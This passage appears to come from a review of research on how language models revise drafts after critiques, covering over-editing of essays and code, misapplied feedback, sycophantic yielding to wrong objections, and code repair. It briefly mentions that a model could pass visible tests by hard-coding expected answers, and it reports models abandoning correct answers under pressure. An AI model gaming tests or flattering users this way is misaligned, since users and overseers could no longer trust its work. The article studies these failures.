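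Across the specialist-knowledge tasks, the typical loss looks small. Yen and colleagues compared each first attempt with the best later one, meaning the one that met the most requirements. With critiques based on the rubric, the later attempt failed 2.1% of the requirements that the first had met, about the same as the 2.2% for fresh attempts. Both figures are much lower than the research agents' break rates, partly because the researchers counted losses only in the best later attempt, which naturally has few.

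If a model has a 2% chance of breaking each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, it will break at least one about 29% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁷), and breaking one can be enough to fail the task.

### Needless rewriting of essays

In prose, a small change of wording can alter the meaning, so it is hard to tell harmless rewording from damage. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares revisions by models with revisions by people. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers later had three models revise the same drafts using the same comments.

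The models changed the essays far more than the students did. The researchers measured how much each revision altered the mix of words in the essay, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Those by Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal. The students typically changed their use of any class of word by less than 5%.

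One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku had instructions to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits and kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument no longer makes sense.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Their prompts combined an instruction such as "fix the grammar" with an expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so following the prompt could mean changing more than the grammar. The students could also ignore comments they disliked. But it's hard to imagine an expert's comment that called for that reversal.

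### Needless rewriting of code

Programs allow a cleaner test because software can check whether a rewritten program still works. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python programs. Reversing the bugs gives a known minimal fix of at most two lines. The models received a task description and the faulty program, followed by "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." This prompt contains no critique, so the results show how models edit when they have to find the fault themselves.

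The main measure is the *excess edit distance*. Let *d* be the number of tokens that separate two programs, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions, divided by the length of the longer one. The excess is then

*d*(model's program, faulty program) − *d*(minimal fix, faulty program)

If the minimal fix replaces one token in a 100-token program and a model replaces 20, the model scores 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, which is the fraction it replaced minus the fraction it needed to replace. The researchers averaged this score over only the repairs that passed the tests.

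Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195, so roughly a fifth of the code changed unnecessarily. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a bug that needed a one-line correction. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess to 0.131. It also raised the share of programs repaired from 81.5% to 83.7%. The table shows the excess for six models.

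| Model | Plain request | Request to preserve the code | Plain request, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Reasoning made little difference for most models, and the choice of model mattered much more. Larger models didn't reliably avoid unnecessary changes either. In a series of Qwen2.5 coding models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally repaired more programs, but the excess change in their revisions rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

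To find out what the models were adding, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs that had an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way. Both kinds of change might be welcome in a new program. More worryingly, 35% changed the program's outputs or side effects, so a repair that passes the tests may still break something they don't check. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a file of separate records with a single list, which could break any other software that reads the file.

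A critique that identified the bug might reduce this behaviour, because the model wouldn't need to guard against several possible faults. But the research agents broke more after a specific comment than after a bare request to revise, which suggests the opposite. Nobody seems to have tested this on the same programs.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit out of Qwen3-4B, a small model. They used four methods, then tested the model on kinds of bug it hadn't seen in training. The last column shows its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test. Before training, it scored 32.6%.

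| Training method | New bugs repaired | Excess edit distance | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Training the model to imitate minimal fixes taught it to reverse particular kinds of bugs. It repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had seen in training but less than half of the bugs of new kinds, and it became much worse at programming in general. Reinforcement learning produced small edits without these problems.

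In reinforcement learning, a working repair earned a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair earned −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a failed one, but this did not visibly lower the repair rate. A reward for correctness alone left the excess at 0.189, so the model made smaller edits only when the reward penalized excess. This may explain why models over-edit, if their developers mostly reward programs for passing tests.

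The shift to smaller edits also carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where the average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3. The share of bugs repaired hardly changed (7.4% before and 7.0% after). Because so few repairs succeeded, this is only weak evidence about realistic work.

### Feedback applied where it doesn't belong

A comment often stays in the conversation after the model has dealt with it, and it can affect later answers. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." These are standing instructions for future answers, not requests to revise a draft, but the model still has to make a similar decision about where a comment applies.

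They tested each piece of feedback on three kinds of request. Suppose a user's feedback is to reply to specific Python coding questions with only code. A request for a basic queue in Python is *in scope*. A question about good C++ libraries is *near scope*, because it resembles an in-scope request but the feedback doesn't apply. A question about the Haitian revolution is *out of scope*.

The researchers compared the answers of Mistral-7B, a small model, with and without the feedback. For requests in scope, a score of 1 means the model followed the feedback much better than before. For the other two kinds of request, the score is the size of the change in either direction, so the ideal is 0.

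| Method | In scope (higher is better) | Near or out of scope (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO, the researchers' training method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With the feedback in the prompt, the model changed its behaviour nearly as much where the feedback was irrelevant as where it applied, despite an instruction to use it only when applicable. When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback was relevant, the unwanted change halved, but the model also followed the feedback less where it did apply.

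Some change would appear even without feedback, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. This probably explains only a small part of the 0.503, since the most cautious method in the study scored 0.133.

To limit unwanted changes, C3PO uses GPT-4 to write requests where the feedback applies and similar ones where it doesn't. The model revises its answers to the first group, and C3PO trains it to prefer the revised versions and to answer all other requests as before. When Stephan and colleagues trained on the first group alone, the unwanted change was 0.517, so the model apparently also needs examples where the feedback doesn't apply.

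Mistral-7B is an old and weak model, but newer work on chatbots that remember their users describes the same problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) finds that these systems retrieve personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models then pay more attention to those details than to the question. In *PairPref* (2026), models often pick the right reply when choosing between two, yet apply a stored preference in both of the answers they write themselves. They can apparently recognise that a preference is irrelevant and still apply it. Until models improve, users can help by saying where a comment applies, for example "in this summary only".

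### When a wider rewrite is justified

Some critiques do call for changes throughout the draft. One of the format comments for the research agents asks for clearer language, suitable for a reader with no prior knowledge. To follow it, a reviser should rewrite most of the sentences while keeping the facts. A rubric that checks facts would grade such a revision fairly, while edit distance would penalise the changes the critique asked for.

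A narrow critique can also require many changes. If a reviewer asks for a clearer function name, the model has to change every line that uses the function. Zhu and colleagues leave redesigns and new features out of their study for this reason. Even when the bug is small, a large edit isn't always a mistake. One annotator examined 100 working repairs with a high excess, reached a verdict on 96, and judged 17 of those to be reasonable alternative fixes.

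Sometimes the draft isn't worth preserving, as with the small code models that did better without seeing their failed programs, or a summary that misunderstands the whole post. Starting over is sensible in such cases, as long as the user knows that anything in the old draft may be lost.

A model may also be able to improve a whole text while letting the user control the details. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observed that models tend to scatter edits that change the meaning, while people group related changes into self-contained edits that preserve it. To make arguments more suitable for a discussion, they trained a model to suggest edits one sentence at a time, so that a user can accept or reject each one separately. After several rounds, the arguments were nearly as appropriate as after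 a full rewrite.

A reviser that notices a second fault could make the requested change and mention the other problem separately. This matters more when the revision is hard for the user to check. Programmers usually have software that highlights every changed line, and anyone can reread a three-sentence summary. But the reports from four of the research agents averaged about 4,500 tokens, and few users would notice a missing paragraph in a text that long.

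## Wrong critiques and unjustified objections

Some critiques are wrong, so a model that follows all of them will sometimes make a good draft worse. How often this happens depends partly on the quality of the drafts. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 143 correct programs and 157 faulty ones. It caught every faulty program but also rejected 26 correct ones, so 86% of its objections were justified. If only one program in ten were faulty, the same error rates would produce 164 unjustified objections for every 100 justified ones. As models write better drafts, a larger share of critiques will be wrong unless the critics improve.

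Human critics also make mistakes, though how often is unclear. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that judges found only 88% of human comments on student essays accurate and helpful, but they rejected some legitimate comments, such as the terse "comma after to".

### Measuring selectivity

*Selectivity* is the share of correct critiques that a reviser accepts minus the share of wrong critiques it accepts. A reviser that accepts all critiques, or none, has a selectivity of zero.

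Suppose that accepting a correct critique always turns a wrong draft into a right one, and accepting a wrong critique does the reverse. Let *q* be the share of critiques that are correct, and let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the shares of correct and wrong critiques that the reviser accepts. The average change in accuracy is then

*qA*₁ − (1 − *q*)*A*₂

This is 2*q* − 1 for a reviser that accepts every critique, so it is negative when more than half the critiques are wrong. The table compares that reviser with one that accepts 80% of correct critiques and 20% of wrong ones, a selectivity of 60 points.

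| Correct critiques out of 100 | Net gain in right drafts, accepting everything | Net gain, choosier reviser |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +80 | +70 |
| 70 | +40 | +50 |
| 50 | 0 | +30 |
| 30 | −40 | +10 |
| 10 | −80 | −10 |

The obedient reviser does better when the critic is very reliable, because the more selective reviser loses more by rejecting correct critiques than it gains by rejecting wrong ones. The two do equally well when 80% of the critiques are correct.

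### Challenging answers that are right

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of unjustified objections, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without giving a reason. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

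The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was usually modest. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Claude 1.3 changed 71.4% of its wrong answers and 59.9% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 35 points. Changing a wrong answer doesn't necessarily correct it, so these differences make the models look better than they were.

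Two objections that contained no information about the question lowered accuracy by very different amounts. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9.

Some newer models are less likely to give in to wrong objections. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests prompts that attribute a wrong option to an AI, an expert, a majority or a student. GPT-5.4 switched to that option on 10.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without such a prompt, and Qwen3-32B on 27.5%. Attributing the option to an expert caused the most switches in all four models tested. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro was much more robust than Qwen3-VL on questions about videos, though an explicit denial still lowered Gemini's accuracy.

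Reasoning training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), the accuracy of three reasoning models on questions with images fell by an average of 26% to 29% after a user denied their answers.

Asking a model to review work without giving it a critique can also do harm. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that coding agents asked to review a change with no defect usually edit the code anyway.

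### How the form of an objection changes the result

Most of these tests use only unjustified objections, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave the same models both correct and wrong objections. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five collections, covering general knowledge, logic and medicine. Then they challenged each model with a different answer from another model. If the original answer was wrong, they chose a correct one as the challenge, so about half of the objections were correct.

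They put each objection in several forms. They also showed the model both answers side by side in a new conversation and asked which was more accurate. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| Form of the objection | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 |
| The challenger's full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 |
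| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 |
| A short comment on where the reasoning went wrong | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.8 |
| About half of the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 17.6 |
| The answer alone, with a formal request to assess it | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 |
| Both answers side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 |

Three of the forms supply only a letter, yet the models accepted between 16% and 76% of the wrong letters, depending on the phrasing. "The answer should be C" may have worked so well because it resembles an instruction, which developers train models to follow.

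Including more of the reasoning behind an objection made the models more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. They also responded to the quality of the reasoning. In a sample of 319 cases, another model scored both arguments out of 25. On average, the objection scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer when the model under test accepted the objection, and 2.6 points lower when it kept its answer.

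Kim and Khashabi's conclusion that casual assertiveness changes answers indiscriminately holds for Llama 3.3 70B but not for GPT-4.1. When the user said "The answer should be C", Llama accepted 97.8% of the correct objections and 97.5% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted 82.1% and 46.6%. That 35.5-point gap was GPT-4.1's highest selectivity for any form of objection. The average selectivity is low mostly because some models accepted almost every objection.

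At least two models disagreed on every question, so the questions were probably harder to judge than typical ones. Selectivity may be higher when a user objects to something obviously right.

### Why models both resist and yield

These results seem to contradict *Feedback Friction*, where models often failed to correct their answers even after ten good critiques. Differences in how readily models revise their answers don't explain the discrepancy, because Llama 3.3 and both Llama 4 models appear in both studies.

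Part of the explanation is that the tasks differ. Most of Kim and Khashabi's forms of objection supply the new answer, so the model only has to repeat a letter. Similarly, when Guey and Bougault offered models a finished edit, the models usually accepted it. In *Feedback Friction*, however, software masked the final answer, so the model had to work it out.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the difficulty of the fix matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. It then reviewed its own solutions without an answer key and revised the ones it rejected.

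| First answer | Rejected in review | Changed in revision | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (48) | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| Right (52) | 18 | 3 | 15 |

If changing the answer counts as accepting the critique, the model accepted 78% of the justified rejections and 17% of the unjustified ones, a selectivity of 61 points. But when it changed a wrong answer, it gave another wrong answer in 23 of 32 cases, so a study that recorded only final accuracy would make the model look far more resistant to critiques than it was.

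The model may have solved each problem again without weighing the critiques, though. It would then also tend to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones. Even a critique that rightly rejects an answer can give a bad reason, which would make the answer harder to repair.

The scores for reasoning quality suggest that an objection's plausibility also affects whether models yield to it. But plausibility can't be the main cause, since models often yield to objections that contain no argument.

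Another common explanation is that training on human preferences teaches models to please users. This would fit Kim and Khashabi's finding that seven of the eight models accepted full reasoning more often in conversation than in side-by-side judging. But other results suggest the explanation is incomplete.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small models evidence that their answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when the evidence was presented as a "reference note" and 53.9% when the user presented the same text as their own opinion. The other three models showed the same pattern. If sycophancy were the main reason for the corrections, we would expect more of them when the text was presented as the user's opinion.

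In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The last training stage taught it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and did not reward user approval. Compared with a neutral request to review its answer, telling the model that the answer was wrong lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points before that stage and by 9.2 points after it. The base model's earlier training may have contributed to the drop, but training for correctness evidently doesn't prevent models from yielding to objections and may make them yield more.

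Laban and colleagues suggest a different problem with the training data. If users in the training conversations mostly challenge answers that are wrong, a model could learn to change its answer whenever a user objects.

The same model can also both resist criticism and yield to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. Sometimes they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

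When the advice disagreed with Gemma's initial answer, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the initial answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

Yet Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an independent adviser with accuracy *s* picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

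*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*]

A model that receives opposing advice should keep its answer only when it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer and the advice was 70% accurate, it usually switched unless its confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which made the advice uninformative, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. Overall, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have.

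A visible draft and a contrary comment can therefore push a model in opposite directions, and small differences in the setup may determine which effect is stronger. The overreaction doesn't require a user's opinion, because the advice was presented as coming from another model.

The explanation the data best support is that the tasks differ, especially in whether the critique supplies the answer and how hard the fix is. Training to please users probably contributes, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

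### The cost of checking a critique first

One remedy is to have the model evaluate a critique before acting on it. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new conversation and asking the model to compare the two answers. Compared with sending the full reasoning as a follow-up, this reduced acceptance of wrong objections by 14 percentage points, but it also reduced acceptance of correct ones by 11. At those rates, the check improves accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of the objections are correct.

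Filtering critiques before the reviser sees them has a similar drawback. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), unfiltered feedback on 200 answers led a model to correct 5 of 76 wrong answers and spoil 3 of 124 right ones. With a filter that removed 80% of the feedback records, the model spoiled no right answers but corrected only one wrong one. Final accuracy was almost the same (63.0% unfiltered and 62.5% filtered).

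A more precise critic may work better. Tanveer replaced self-review with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, which rejected only one right answer instead of 18. It also caught fewer wrong answers, 27 instead of 41, but the reviser corrected 12 of them, compared with 9 after self-review, and made no right answers wrong. The sample is too small to show that using this critic produces higher final accuracy than self-review.

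A critique can also explain what is wrong with the reasoning instead of only rejecting the answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that such critiques rarely made models abandon right answers, though the test used only 20 right answers per model.

Training a model to resist unjustified objections can also make it reject valid ones. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on conversations where half the challenges called for a change and half didn't. Their best version reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.5 points to 3.8. They point out that a model trained never to change its answer would lose no accuracy on their test but would be useless to someone with a real correction. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training only for resistance destroyed models' ability to accept correct answers.

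Ma and colleagues found that training newer models to resist unsupported pressure can also make them less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 32.9 points less often after this training, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when shown evidence. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and slightly improved the use of evidence, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable.

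The two behaviours may conflict partly because they rely on many of the same neurons. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour on one set of questions, and the two groups had 32 to 45 neurons in common, depending on the model.

Training on both behaviours together worked better, improving both in 9 of 16 combinations of model and task. It worked least well with Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training. On three of the four tasks, training made that model more likely to give up a right answer.

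## Revising code from comments, model critiques and test results

Revisions to code are easier to check than revisions to prose, because software can run the new program and compare its output with the right answer. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) describe a task that asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. A model's draft sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. This gives the right total for the example in the task, where every number is positive, and fails only if the list contains a negative number or a zero.

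A model revising code could pass a test it can see by hard-coding the expected answer. Researchers often withhold some tests for this reason, as programming contests do. In the contest format that *RefineRL* (2026) describes, contestants see the problem and a few public tests, but their solutions must pass private tests to count.

The reviser of a faulty program may have a person's comment, raw test output or a model's explanation to work from. One person commented that a program "needs to disregard negatives and 0", which more or less gives the fix. Raw test output for the same program might show that it returned 6 instead of 15 for the list 10, −2, 5, 7, 3. That result is certainly true, but the reviser has to work out the cause. A model's explanation can be as direct as a person's, but it may give the wrong cause, such as the sorting.

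### Human critiques of failing programs

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of revising code from human comments, using CodeGen-Mono, a base model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 simple Python tasks. The model wrote 30 programs for each task, and for 321 tasks all 30 were wrong. For each of these tasks, annotators picked a program that looked fairly easy to correct, wrote a critique of it, and then corrected it with as few edits as possible. This took an average of 27 minutes per program. The researchers kept 195 examples in which the critique was accurate and the corrected program passed its tests.

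The researchers first gave the faulty programs and their critiques to the model without fine-tuning it. As a control, they shuffled the critiques so that each program came with a critique of a different one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to revise programs, using the critiques and corrections from only 44 tasks, and tested it on 128 others.

| Reviser | One revision passes | At least one of ten passes |
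|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shuffled critiques | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Untrained, matching critiques | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned, matching critiques | 19% | 47% |

The untrained model evidently used the critiques, since it did several times better with matching critiques than with shuffled ones. This comparison may overstate the advantage, because a critique of a different program could mislead the model, and the experiment had no version without a critique. The model was still nearly useless as a reviser, passing only 2% of the time with an accurate critique.

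Fine-tuning raised that rate almost tenfold, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from better use of critiques. The paper reports the shuffled control only for the untrained model, and a base model could also learn from 44 examples to return a lightly edited program. The trained reviser also did worse when a critique covered more bugs, which was a common problem because the human critiques covered 1.8 bugs on average.

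Chen and colleagues used the reviser to produce training data. It had correctly fixed at least one program for 78 of the 128 tasks, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono to write those 78 programs directly from the task descriptions. On 100 other tasks, this model's programs passed 36% of the time, up from 26% before training. Training on the annotators' corrections gave 33%, and training on the collection's reference solutions gave 22%. They suggest that the reference solutions helped less because they looked less like the model's own code.

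Critiques and corrections from InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, worked worse than the human ones, with final scores of 19% and 25% in two versions. Of the 50 InstructGPT critiques the researchers read, 14% identified nothing to fix, although every program was wrong, and another 8% were irrelevant. InstructGPT often corrected the program anyway, so its revisions could be quite independent of its critiques.

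### Repair and fresh attempts on the same budget

CodeGen-Mono had already failed 30 times on these tasks, so fresh attempts were a weak alternative to repair. Fresh attempts are a stronger alternative when a model sometimes succeeds. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model. For repair, the model received the error message from a failed test, explained the fault and wrote a new version of the program. The alternative was to generate the same total number of programs, all written from scratch.

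The result depended on how they spent the budget. On a set of 300 programming problems, GPT-4 did best with many drafts and few revisions:

- Ten drafts with one revision each come to 20 programs. This solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs.
- Two drafts with ten revisions each come to 22 programs. This solved 0.97 times as many problems as 22 fresh programs.

If fresh programs solved 60 problems out of 100 at either budget, the first plan would solve 63 and the second about 58.

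A simple calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose each fresh program has a 10% chance of being right, each revision has a 15% chance, and all attempts are independent. At least one of twenty fresh programs would then be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Ten drafts with one revision each would succeed 93% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.85¹⁰), and two drafts with ten revisions each would succeed 97% of the time. GPT-4's results showed the opposite pattern, presumably because ten revisions of a bad draft tend to share its flaws. More drafts give a better chance that at least one is close to a working program.

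Repair gave modest gains at best. GPT-4 solved 8% more problems on this set, and Code Llama solved 10% more on an easier one. These comparisons count programs and ignore the tokens used for explanations, but the trends were similar when the researchers counted tokens instead.

The researchers suspected that poor explanations limited repair, and tested this by replacing the critic. When a stronger model explained the faults, the weaker models' revisions succeeded more often than fresh attempts at every budget. To replace GPT-4's own critiques, the researchers had 16 programmers write critiques of 40 failed programs, two for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 revisions from each critique.

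| Problem difficulty | Revisions correct, GPT-4's critiques | Revisions correct, human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only 2 of the programmers' 80 critiques contained code, so the programmers weren't simply writing the fix. On a quick reading, the researchers found 7 of the programmers' critiques clearly wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

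These counts give a rough limit on how many failures bad critiques could have caused. Of the revisions that used GPT-4's explanations, 40% followed clearly wrong critiques. If all of those revisions failed, they would account for 40 percentage points of the 66.7% failure rate. With human critiques, the limit is 9 points of 47.4%. Most of the failures with human critiques therefore followed critiques that looked correct. Many of these were probably GPT-4's own failures as a reviser, although a critique can look correct and still leave out something important.

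The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The comparisons the studies introduced are still useful.

### The same faulty programs with different feedback

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every reviser the same faulty programs with six kinds of feedback, which makes it easier to separate the critic's failures from the reviser's. Its 572 tasks include short exercises (HumanEval), functions that depend on the rest of a project (CoderEval) and real bugs reported on GitHub. GPT-4o mini wrote two kinds of critique, one without seeing the correct program and the other after comparing the correct and faulty programs. The table shows how often a single revision passed, averaged over five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

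| Feedback | Short exercises | Project functions | GitHub bugs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Warnings from a code checker | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Failed tests | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Model's critique, solution not seen | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Model's critique, solution seen | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
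| Several kinds combined | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% | 63.6% |

Revisers fixed fewer programs overall when given critiques written without the solution than when they knew only that the code was wrong, so some critiques must have led them away from fixes they could have found. One program passed too many arguments to a function. The test's error message showed this directly, and the reviser who saw it removed the extra argument. The critique raised several other issues instead, and the reviser responded by adding error handling but left the extra argument in place.

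Models often failed to fix the code even when the critic had seen the solution. After one revision, 37% of the programs were still wrong, as were 59% of the project functions, though some of these critiques may still have been poor. More rounds helped somewhat. Over three rounds of such critiques, GPT-4o's success on the project functions rose from 38.9% to 51.6%, compared with a rise from 35.5% to 39.1% when it was told only that the code was wrong.

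In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this study with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feedback from failed tests again worked best, and the critiques written without the solution came last for GPT-4o and almost last for Claude. But the researchers reused the original programs and critiques, so any peculiarity of that one critic would affect the results of both studies.

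In a small Java version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini had to fix 50 programs with faulty logic. Giving it failed tests produced no statistically significant improvement over simply asking it to fix the code. One likely reason is that the tests only check whether a condition is true. A failed test of this kind can show which check failed without showing what the program returned, so it gives the model little information beyond the fact that the code is wrong.

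Whether raw test output is useful also depends on the reviser. Han and colleagues tested nine combinations of feedback on 1,140 Python tasks, including feedback from simulated novices, who mostly restate error messages, and simulated experts, who see the solution. The table shows the share of tasks that four models solved within ten rounds.

| Model | First attempt | All test results | Test results and novice | Expert, no test results | Expert and all test results |
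|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 64.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 37.5% | 48.2% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0% | 45.3% | 54.3% | 75.9% | 57.1% |

(All the models also received any error messages from the compiler.)

DeepSeek-Coder gained only 2.3 points from ten rounds of complete test results, but it gained 13 points when a novice put those results into words. With an expert's comments, it did about as well as GPT-4o. This small model could evidently write many of the corrections but couldn't work out from the test results what was wrong. GPT-4o needed much less help with that step, and the novice added only two points to its score. Qwen1.5 32B did much worse when test results were added to an expert's comments. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with complicated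 feedback.

This also helps explain why a model's explanation is useful in some studies and harmful in others. The simulated novice was GPT-4o, a stronger model than DeepSeek-Coder, and it had the test results. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the critic was GPT-4o mini, which is weaker than most of the revisers. An explanation is likely to help if the critic has information the reviser lacks or is better at diagnosing faults. Otherwise, the raw test results are a safer choice.

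### Whether repair now beats starting again

The case for repair has become stronger since 2023, mainly for capable models with informative feedback. Part of the reason is that better models write better drafts. Verma, who found that small models did worse when they could see their failed program, also measured how this penalty changes with ability. The weakest model solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt, and seeing its failed program lowered its score by 13.8 points compared with fresh attempts. The strongest solved 71% on its first attempt, and the drop was 1.9 points. Across six versions of the models, better first attempts were closely associated with smaller penalties. Six is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a better draft gives the model more to build on.

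*How Many Tries Does It Take?* gives figures for somewhat stronger models on 164 short Python exercises, with up to five attempts at each.

| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by fresh attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |

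The paper concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than fresh attempts, but the comparison seems unfair to fresh attempts. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the token counts suggest that fresh attempts continued to five programs for every exercise. For Llama 3.3 70B, that would be 820 fresh programs at about 280 tokens each, compared with 236 programs in the repair runs. If the fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success and needed about as many programs as repair, they would have used roughly 67,000 tokens, well below the 112,000 for repair. In Verma's experiments, where both methods stopped at the first success, fresh attempts used fewer tokens at every size.

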